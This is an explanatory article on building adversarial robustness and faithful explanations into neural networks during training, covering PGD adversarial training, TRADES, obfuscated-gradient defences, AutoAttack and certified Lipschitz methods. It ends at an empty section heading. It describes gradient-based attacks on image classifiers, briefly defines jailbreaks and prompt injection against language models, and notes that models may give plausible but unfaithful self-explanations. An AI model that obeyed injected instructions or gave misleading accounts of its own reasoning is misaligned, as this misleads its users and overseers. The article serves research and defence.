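# Building adversarial robustness and human-readable explanations into AI models during training

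## What does it mean to build defences and explanations in during training?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to mislead it. An explanation, in this field, is a human-readable account of why a model produced a particular output. Developers can pursue either property after training by adding something to the finished model, such as a filter that screens incoming text or a program that highlights the parts of a photograph that seem to have influenced the answer. Researchers call these additions post hoc methods. Developers can also design the training so that the model itself has the property. For models with built-in explanations, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the term "self-interpretable" in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, and list "ante-hoc", "inherently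 interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as synonyms.

Research on the two properties began separately. Spammers were adding harmless words to their messages to get past filters by 2004, but the study of attacks on deep neural networks largely dates from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that they could make a network misclassify an image with changes a person would hardly notice, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. They also mixed such examples into the training data of a small network that read handwritten digits, and its error rate on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, against about 1.3% to 1.6% with the usual techniques. This was the first attempt at training on attacks, though its purpose was to improve ordinary accuracy. Simple models such as decision trees had always been readable, but most researchers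 tried to explain deep networks only after training. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) was an early attempt to build a network whose explanation is part of its own calculation.

### What training can change

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values and the outputs are scores, one for each category. Training requires a loss function, which turns each answer into a single number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The training program calculates the gradient of the loss, a list showing how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, takes more examples and repeats. In symbols, it looks for parameters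 $\theta$ that make the average of $L(\theta, x, y)$ small over pairs of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$.

The same calculus also gives a different gradient, which measures how the output, or the loss, changes with each *input* value when the parameters are held fixed. Attackers use this gradient to alter inputs, which ordinary training does not do, and many explanation methods also start from it.

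The ordinary training loss does not measure how well a model resists attack or whether a person can understand it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that a deep network can represent a function that resists small changes to its input, but standard training does not push the network towards one, so the training procedure has to include that objective. Adversarial training does this through the data, by generating attacked inputs against the model as it learns and training on them. Formally, it minimises the loss under the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. Developers can also add a term to the loss, such as a penalty when the network's explanations do not match its actual behaviour, or design the network so that its calculation has to pass through quantities a person can name.

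Each of these measures changes the function that leads from input to output, whereas a post hoc method leaves it unchanged. A filter may stop a hostile image before it reaches the classifier, but if the image gets through, the classifier still mislabels it. An explanation program may describe a tangled calculation well or badly, but it cannot simplify the calculation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that post hoc explanation may be the only option for a model that already exists. Further training of an existing model, which is common with language models, counts here as building in because it changes the parameters.

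### Attacks and their limits

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In Mądry's lecture slides, *Robustness and Interpretability*, a classifier labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence, but labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence after a pattern too faint to notice is added. Random noise does much less harm. Szegedy and colleagues added so much of it to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy to zero.

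Whether a model is "robust" depends on what the attacker is allowed to do, and a threat model states those limits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want to cause any error or one particular error. For example, someone who writes malware wants a detector to classify it as harmless, and has no interest in getting harmless programs flagged as malicious. A threat model also matters to people who expect no attacker, because a deliberate search for the worst case might find failures that random tests miss. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

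For images, the usual limit on capability is a maximum change to each pixel value. A colour image stores the red, green and blue of every pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every one of those numbers by up to 8, about 3% of the range. It is the most commonly reported setting for CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of this size are unrealistically strong, since simple detection programs catch nearly all of them, and that results on such small images carry over poorly to larger ones. Carlini and colleagues concede that per-pixel limits match real threats badly, but argue that a model that fails under this narrow limit will almost certainly fail under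 more realistic ones too, although success proves much less. That seems right, so the 8/255 limit is useful for comparing defences but a poor guide to whether a model in a street camera is safe.

An attacker's knowledge depends mainly on whether they can see the model's parameters. A white-box attacker can see them, and so can calculate the gradient with respect to the input and use it to construct the attack. A black-box attacker must either send the model many queries or prepare the attack on a different network and hope that it transfers, which it often does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, uses the same division.

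The difference is large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR10 network against attacks within 8/255. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that it got right, was 87.3%. Its robust accuracy, the share that it still got right under attack, depended on where the attack came from:

| Source of the attack | Gradient steps | Accuracy |
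|---|---|---|
| The network's own parameters | 20 | 45.8% |
| The network's own parameters | 7 | 50.0% |
| A separately trained copy | 7 | 64.2% |
| A copy trained only on ordinary images | 7 | 86.0% |

A developer who tested only with the last of these would have thought the network nearly immune. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that the attacker knows the whole design, and they insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Even then, robust accuracy is an upper limit, because someone may later find a better attack. Certified accuracy counts only the test inputs with a mathematical or statistical guarantee that no change within the stated size alters the answer.

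Someone attacking a language model has to add, remove or swap whole words or fragments of words, which are larger changes than a slight adjustment to a pixel. This makes the gradient less useful for finding attacks, and the number of possible changes grows exponentially with the length of the text. But *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that threat models for language models usually set no limit on distance, so the attacker may write any prompt. The attack might be a jailbreak, in which a user's prompt gets the model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, or a prompt injection, in which the model wrongly obeys instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page. Success is also harder to judge than with images, since people disagree about whether a reply is harmful,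 and many of the most important models are proprietary, so outsiders have only black-box access. Schwinn and colleagues reported in early 2025 that automatic attacks on language models still did worse than human jailbreakers, so a language model that survives automatic attack has passed a weaker test than an image classifier that does so.

### Kinds of explanation, and whether to believe them

Suppose a network names the species of a bird in a photograph. An attribution map scores each part of the photograph for its supposed influence on the answer, usually shown as a coloured overlay that might be brightest over the beak. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named properties, such as "hooked beak" or "red crown", and then uses them to predict the species. A prototype model compares parts of the photograph with example parts it learned in training, so its explanation is a set of matched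 image patches. Written reasons are sentences that a language model can produce to explain its own answer. Reasoning text that comes before the answer is called a chain of thought.

An attribution map shows how much each part of an input influences a model's answer. A post hoc program estimates this influence after training, while a self-attributing network calculates it as a step towards its answer. Ji and colleagues warn that without further constraints, these built-in attributions may reflect accidental correlations or complicated interactions between inputs, so readers would misinterpret them.

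Whether to believe an explanation depends on the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output, while a plausible one looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) took this distinction from earlier writers and, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to stop blurring it. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge would base a legal decision on it.

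Asking people whether they like an explanation, or whether it helps them, does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking cases and make better decisions, but every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Better tests change the input or the model. One test deletes the words that the explanation calls decisive and checks whether the answer changes. Another scrambles the model's parameters and checks whether the explanations change. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a method whose explanations stay the same after scrambling explains nothing about the model.

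Jacovi and Goldberg hold built-in explanations to the same tests, and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. Their example is attention, a component of language networks that gives weights to different words. Researchers had treated those weights as built-in explanations until later experiments cast doubt on that reading. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and that it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task.

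The problem is most acute for written explanations, because language models are good at producing fluent prose. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that developers train these models in ways that favour plausible self-explanations over faithful ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

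### A linear example

In the simplest kind of classifier, attack and explanation turn out to use the same numbers. Take one that sorts CIFAR10 photographs into two categories. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, which makes 3,072 inputs. The classifier multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results, with a constant $b$:

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{3072}x_{3072} + b$$

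A positive score means one category, and a negative score means the other. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and every input is between 0 and 1.

An attacker who wants to lower the score reduces each input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. One such change moves the score by only about 0.0003. But all 3,072 changes push in the same direction, and (leaving aside pixels already at the end of their range) the total is

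$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

If the score was 0.9, it is now slightly below zero and the answer has flipped. If the attacker had raised or lowered each input at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out and the score would typically have moved by about 0.02, which is why random noise does so little harm. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the shift equals the limit per input times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, so it can grow with the size of the image while each single change stays just as small. When they attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, using a much looser limit of a quarter of the range per pixel, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

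The classifier's weights explain its answer. Each weight shows whether its input counts for or against the category and how strongly. Because the classifier only adds, the contribution $w_ix_i$ of each input doesn't depend on the other inputs. The weights are also exactly the gradient of the score with respect to the input, so the explanation consists of the same signs that an attacker uses, together with the sizes of the weights.

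This explanation is perfectly faithful but may not be much use to a reader. When Goodfellow and colleagues displayed the signs of their digit classifier's weights as a picture, the pattern looked unrelated to 3s and 7s.

The identity is exact only for linear models, where the gradient is the same for every input. In a deep network, the gradient varies with the input. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to explain their weakness, and a single step along the signs of the gradient did fool the networks they tested. Later work suggests that this explanation is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are unusually non-linear in the direction of an attack, more so than in random directions. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that not every linear classifier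 is vulnerable; in the example above, a photograph with a score of 3 would have survived. The arithmetic still shows that many tiny changes can add up, whether or not the wider theory holds.

An attacker can handle a changing gradient by taking several small steps and recalculating it at each one, as Mądry and colleagues did. But a reader given a single gradient as an explanation learns only how the network behaves very close to one input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola addressed this during training, with a network that produces a new set of weights for every input. A penalty in the loss keeps those weights close to the network's true gradient, so that around each input the network behaves approximately like the linear classifier above. A stronger penalty makes the match closer but can reduce accuracy.

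## How does adversarial training work, and what does it cost?

Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form, which minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause near each example:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input, $\varepsilon$ is the most any single input value may change (8/255, for instance), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs of an input and its label. The maximum inside the brackets represents the attack, and the minimum outside represents the training. The formula does not depend on any particular method of attack. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no change within the limit can make the network misclassify it.

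Nobody can calculate that maximum exactly for a large network in reasonable time. Adversarial training therefore uses the worst change a search program can find, which gives up the guarantee that the exact maximum would provide. Other training methods try to recover that guarantee.

### One training step

The usual search is projected gradient ascent, which most papers call PGD. For each image in a small batch, the program starts from a random change within the limit. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel value a fixed distance $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. If a value ends up more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, the program puts it back at the limit. This correction is the projection, written $\Pi$:

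$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

For CIFAR10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 on the 0–255 scale, with a limit of 8.

In the second half of the step, the program updates the parameters as in ordinary training, using the altered images in place of the real ones and keeping the original labels. It then discards the altered images, because the network has changed and the next batch needs new attacks. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, shows that the gradient at the worst input is the right one to follow for the whole problem. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

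Adversarial training depends on the search finding changes that are close to the worst possible. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a network that resists this one should resist the others too. They could not rule out a rare change that raises the loss much more.

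Taking one large step instead of several small ones takes less computation, but it failed when the limit was large. The single step produces a narrow range of altered images, and the network learned to handle only those. It did poorly on ordinary images and had no resistance to the multi-step attack. Training against the multi-step attack also failed when the network was too small. When Mądry and colleagues tried it on a very small digit classifier, the network gave the same answer to every image, although it could learn the ordinary task. Their explanation is that the boundary between two categories has to avoid a whole box of possible images around each example, which takes a more complicated boundary than a small network can represent.

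### Why training drops some features

A classifier with two inputs can show how training on attacked examples changes the weights. Let the score be $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with a positive score for category A and a negative one for category B. With weights (2, −1), an example (0.3, 0.2) that belongs to A scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so it is classified correctly. An attacker who may change each input by 0.2 lowers the first and raises the second, giving (0.1, 0.4). The score falls by 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6 to −0.2, so the classifier now answers B.

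With weights (2, 0), the same input scores 0.6. Changing its second value no longer affects the score, so the attacker can lower it by only 0.4, to 0.2, and the answer does not change.

Adversarial training moves the weights in this direction by itself. With the common loss $\log(1+e^{-s})$ for an input that belongs to A and a step size of 1, one update on the original input changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.12, −0.92). One update on the attacked input changes them to about (2.05, −0.78) instead, weakening the second weight almost three times as much. Further updates bring that weight to about zero and leave it there, because if it became positive, the attacker would cut the second input from 0.2 to 0, so that input would contribute nothing.

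The second feature may still have been useful. The original weights give an input of (0.1, 0.5) from class B a score of −0.3, which is correct, while weights of (2, 0) give it 0.2, which is wrong. But an attacker could raise the original score by 0.6, enough to make it wrong too. Every nonzero weight adds to the damage an attack can do, so a feature is worth using only if it usually contributes more than the attacker can take away. Deep networks do not have one fixed weight per feature, but the example suggests that they also lose accuracy on clean inputs because adversarial training discourages them from using patterns that are informative but easy to reverse.

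With ordinary training, the CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy instead of 87.3%.

### Separating accuracy from stability

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides a network's robust error, which is its error rate under attack, into two parts. Natural error comes from images that the network mislabels even when nobody has altered them, and boundary error comes from images that it labels correctly until a permitted change flips the answer. In the CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues, boundary error made up about 41.5 of the 54.2 percentage points of robust error.

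Zhang and colleagues turned this split into a training method called TRADES. It gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))\right]$$

The first term compares the network's output $f(x)$ with the correct label, as in ordinary training. The second compares the output for the original image with the output for an altered version $x'$, and is large when the two differ. The search therefore looks for the change that most disturbs the network's own answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The number $\beta$ (which the paper writes as $1/\lambda$) sets how much stability counts against accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR10 at several settings and attacked it with 20 steps:

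| Weight on stability ($\beta$) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Giving up the first few points of clean accuracy adds much more robustness than giving up later ones. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6. On handwritten digits, with changes limited to 0.1 of the pixel range, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point. With a larger network and $\beta$ at 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR10, against 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same kind of attack.

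An example from Zhang and colleagues proves that some trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable in principle. They imagine inputs along a line, with two categories alternating in stripes as wide as the largest change an attacker can make. A perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but an attacker can push every input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%. Photographs are probably not much like this, because a change of 8/255 rarely turns a picture of a cat into something a person would call a dog. The example therefore doesn't show how much of the accuracy loss on photographs is necessary.

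### Defences that only hid the gradient

In the years after 2013, many researchers proposed defences that seemed to work better than adversarial training and needed less computation, but most were later defeated. The two-input classifier shows why. Suppose its designer keeps the weights (2, −1) but rounds the output, so that it reports only "A" or "B". A tiny change to an input now almost never alters the output, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient ascent has no direction to follow. The classifier would look very robust when tested with that attack. But it still gets the input (0.1, 0.4) wrong, and an attacker who finds that input some other way succeeds as easily as before.

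Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found versions of this in seven of nine defences from a leading conference that year, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Some defences included a step with no usable gradient, such as a program that cleans up the image first. Others added randomness, which made the gradient from a single run misleading. A third kind passed the input through so many repeated calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. Athalye and colleagues got round these obstacles by substituting a smooth approximation for the blocked step, averaging over the randomness, or rewriting the problem. Their attacks reduced six of the seven defences to 9% accuracy or less. The seventh, a defence for handwritten digits, kept 55%, which they attribute to imperfections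 that hampered their attack rather than to the idea behind the defence.

The other two defences both used adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack, as its designers had claimed. The second kept only 15%, even though the attacker could make changes only half as large. To save effort, its designers had prepared multi-step attacks in advance on a different network and used only single-step attacks against the network they were training. Adversarial training therefore withstood attack when the attacks used in training were strong and aimed at the network itself.

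Athalye and colleagues also list checks for a hidden gradient. Attacks with many steps should beat attacks with one, and attackers who can see the parameters should beat those who cannot. Attacks should succeed more often when larger changes are permitted, and always when changes are unlimited. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. A defence that fails any of these checks probably blocks the attack used to test it without being robust. The network of Mądry and colleagues passes the first two checks. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step attack, well above its accuracy against twenty steps, and attacks built on other networks did less damage than attacks that used its own parameters.

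### A standard test

A gradient can also vanish by accident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a CIFAR10 network whose output scores were so large that it gave its answers with almost total confidence. This made the loss so close to zero that the computer rounded nearly all of its gradient to exactly zero, and the standard attack did nothing. The same attack began to succeed after the scores were divided by a constant, which doesn't change the network's answers. They also found that even researchers who tried to follow the testing guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could overestimate robustness, because each team had to tune its attacks by hand.

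AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient ascent that adjust their step size automatically. They start with large steps, halve the step when progress slows, and continue from the most damaging input found so far. One of them uses a new loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores. The third attack uses the network's gradients in a different way. The fourth uses no gradients and instead queries the network up to 5,000 times, so it works even when the gradients are hidden. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

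The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 networks, the best standard version of the attack left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with the usual loss. Automatic step sizes lowered this to 54.0%, and the new loss lowered it to 48.5%. When Croce and Hein ran all four attacks on more than 50 models from 35 papers, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, it was more than 10 percentage points lower.

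Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, used AutoAttack to build a public ranking of robust image classifiers, which grew to more than 120 models. A common test makes results comparable, but a fixed set of attacks is not adapted to any one defence. Croce and Hein themselves call AutoAttack a minimum test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the ranking also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone is known to have obtained. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites later work in which a different attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, and other work which found that TRADES can hide gradients at some training settings. These reports are second-hand, but they fit the earlier pattern of published robustness figures mostly falling when retested.

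### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy without mentioning how well an ordinary network would have done. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, supplied the comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The fairest version sets each robust model against an ordinary one with the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement and size of layers:

| Images and limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to matched ordinary model | Gap, exact matches only |
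|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR10, total distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.52 points | −8.52 points |

CIFAR100 has small photographs in 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000. In the second row, the limit applies to the straight-line distance between the original and altered images instead of the change to each value, and Bunzel considers this a weaker threat.

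Of the 184 models that Bunzel could match by architecture, 94 have only approximate matches, all on the CIFAR sets. For these he used a related architecture because nobody had published the ordinary accuracy of the exact one. The 30 ImageNet matches are exact, so their average loss of 8.52 points is the most reliable figure in the table, although individual results ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. Even the exact matches compare results from different laboratories, and for some of the ordinary ImageNet models Bunzel chose versions from an older training recipe over improved ones, which would make the accuracy loss look smaller than it is. Some of the paper's figure captions also contradict its tables. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR10 model, which cannot be right because the mean is 87.5%.

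The most robust CIFAR10 entry, from 2024, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. This is a large improvement on the 45.8% robust accuracy that the network of Mądry and colleagues achieved in 2017 on an easier test. The best entry still misclassifies almost a quarter of the images under attack, and its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, where the limit on the attacker's changes is half as large, the leading entry has 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. Both leaders come from one ranking whose newest model dates from 2024, and stronger networks may exist outside it.

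The leading CIFAR10 entry supplements adversarial training with MeanSparse, which its designers describe as an enhancement applied after training. On the same list, the model that loses the least clean accuracy scores 4.3 points below the best ordinary model. It combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, and combining them requires no extra training.

### Computing, data and size

Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary parameter update. With seven attack steps, each update therefore takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. Zhang and colleagues, who used ten steps, wrote in 2019 that adversarial training was typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. They also pointed to newer algorithms that were said to remove nearly all of the extra computation. This extra computation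 is limited to training, since a robust network takes no longer to classify an image than an ordinary network of the same size. But robust networks tend to need more parameters, which increases the computation required for every later use.

Adversarial training also benefits from more examples than the standard datasets contain. The second term of TRADES does not use the correct label, so developers can add unlabelled photographs. Others add synthetic images from a generative model. According to Bunzel, about a quarter of the CIFAR10 models in the per-value ranking used additional data, but only one of the 30 ImageNet models did.

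Larger models and more training data may improve robustness even without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters. It measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after alteration. Ten times as much training data was associated with a rate 3.2 percentage points lower on average, and a model ten times as large with a rate 13.4 points lower. For example, the paper's fitted formula for model size gives a success rate of about 42% at 25.6 million parameters and about 29% at 256 million, a fall of nearly a third.

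The amount of training data has a much weaker effect than it appears to, because larger models usually also have more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted data and model size together, ten times the data accounted for less than half a point, while ten times the model size accounted for 12.5 points. The quality of the data seemed to matter more than the amount. Attacks defeated the best model 10.3% of the time. It had learned from 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many came close but did not match it.

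These results give little evidence of how a model would perform against a determined attacker, because Zimmerli and colleagues used colour shifts, overlaid shapes, image corruption and artistic renderings, none of which uses the model's gradient. They also trained three copies of one network on images with overlaid shapes. The copies learned to cope with shapes in new arrangements, but not with new colours.

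Zimmerli and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained networks of various sizes on large sets of synthetic CIFAR10 images and tested them with AutoAttack and a 40-step gradient attack. Robustness rose with network size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. It levelled off near 90% robust accuracy, partly because people could no longer recognise the original category of some altered images either.

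## Can a model be trained so that its resistance is provable?

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging changes that a search program can find, but a worse change may exist. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested a small network that classifies handwritten digits in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked an image of an eight with 200 steps of projected gradient ascent and ten random restarts, and the network still classified it correctly. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

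A certificate guarantees that no change within the allowed size can make the network misclassify a given image. *LiST* (2026) points out that the true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy is the lower limit because a proof can fail even where the network is robust.

Proving that an arbitrary network is robust is hard because the time an exact check takes can grow exponentially with the network's size. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) tested an adversarially trained CIFAR10 network that kept 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with changes of up to 2/255. Given up to ten minutes per image, a verification program certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. Many of the others were probably robust too, but the program could not prove it. Researchers therefore train networks in ways that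 make the proof easier.

### Limiting how far the output can move

A network's Lipschitz constant, $K$, is the most its output can change for each unit of change in its input. Suppose a network gives an image a score of 0.8, where a positive score means category A and a negative one means category B, and suppose $K$ is 2. An attacker who moves the image by a distance $d$ can lower the score by at most $2d$. The score must fall by 0.8 to change the answer, so the image is safe within a radius of 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. Distance here means straight-line distance, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. If $K$ is known in advance, certifying the image takes no more computation than classifying it.

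With more than two categories, the guaranteed radius depends on the gap between the two highest scores. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of this research, gives the radius as that gap divided by $K\sqrt{2}$. A gap of 0.5 in a network with $K = 1$ therefore guarantees a radius of about 0.35.

A developer can find $K$ for a whole network by multiplying the constants of its layers. If the first layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most 3 and the second by at most 2, together they can stretch it by at most 6. But the product may be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can double a distance, so the product is 4, but the pair returns the original values, so its true constant is 1. Ten such pairs in a row would have a product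 of about a million, which would make the certified radius about a million times too small.

Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. An orthogonal layer only rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves every distance, and no layer stretches a direction that another shrinks. Each layer has a constant of 1, so the product of their constants is 1 for any number of layers, which is also the true constant of the layers combined. The simple functions between the layers must not stretch distances either, and most of the usual ones do not.

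A small $K$ alone does not guarantee a large radius. Dividing all the scores by ten shrinks both $K$ and the gap between the scores tenfold, so the radius stays the same. The training loss therefore has to reward a wide gap, for instance by penalising every image whose gap is less than $K\sqrt{2}$ times the radius the developer wants. On one CIFAR10 photograph, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary network's gap of 10.2 vanished after a change of only about 0.07, while a network with $K = 1$ had a certified radius of about 0.24.

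Developers have kept layers orthogonal in several ways. Adding a penalty to the loss is simple but makes the layers only approximately orthogonal. Computing each layer from unrestricted parameters with a formula makes it exactly orthogonal, but the program must repeat the calculation throughout training. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead made each training step rotate one orthogonal layer into another. They approximate this rotation with a few matrix multiplications and correct the accumulated error after each pass through the data. They also replaced convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with shifts that move part of the data one position sideways or up and down. They prove that a convolution within a single channel of the image preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, with or without a change of sign.

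These changes allowed them to train networks with one and two billion parameters, while most earlier systems had 32 million or fewer. The table gives their ImageNet results, with a separate network trained for each radius:

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (earlier) | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet (earlier), with generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
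| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet (earlier) | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues report a gain of 8 percentage points at radius 1, but the only earlier network in their comparison at that radius is about forty times smaller. They also report a gain of 3 points at radius 36/255, though BRONet, which was trained with the help of generated images, is only half a point behind. The gain in accuracy on unaltered photographs is more impressive, but the larger network with a guarantee at radius 1 still gets fewer than half of them right.

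A radius of 1 is also small. Within it, an attacker can change a single pixel value by its full range, or a thousand values by 8/255 each. If the attacker changes every value in a 224 × 224 colour photograph equally, each can move by less than one step on the 0–255 scale. The ImageNet ranking on RobustBench lets an attacker change every value by up to 4/255, which can move the same photograph a distance of about 6.

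Progress has been faster on CIFAR10. A 2021 network in the comparison by Hu and colleagues had 74.6% clean accuracy and 32.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255. Their largest CIFAR10 network, trained with generated images, reaches 92.7% and 55.8%. The robust CIFAR10 models that Bunzel surveyed averaged 76.4% under attack at a slightly larger distance, so provable accuracy is still well below measured accuracy under attack. More data helps, but each gain requires much more of it. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

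Brau and colleagues write that the method does not carry over easily to transformers, the design behind most current language models. Attention multiplies the input by quantities that depend on the input, so there is no fixed limit on how fast its output can change as the input changes. Researchers have built replacements for attention that do have such a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

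### Carrying ranges through the network

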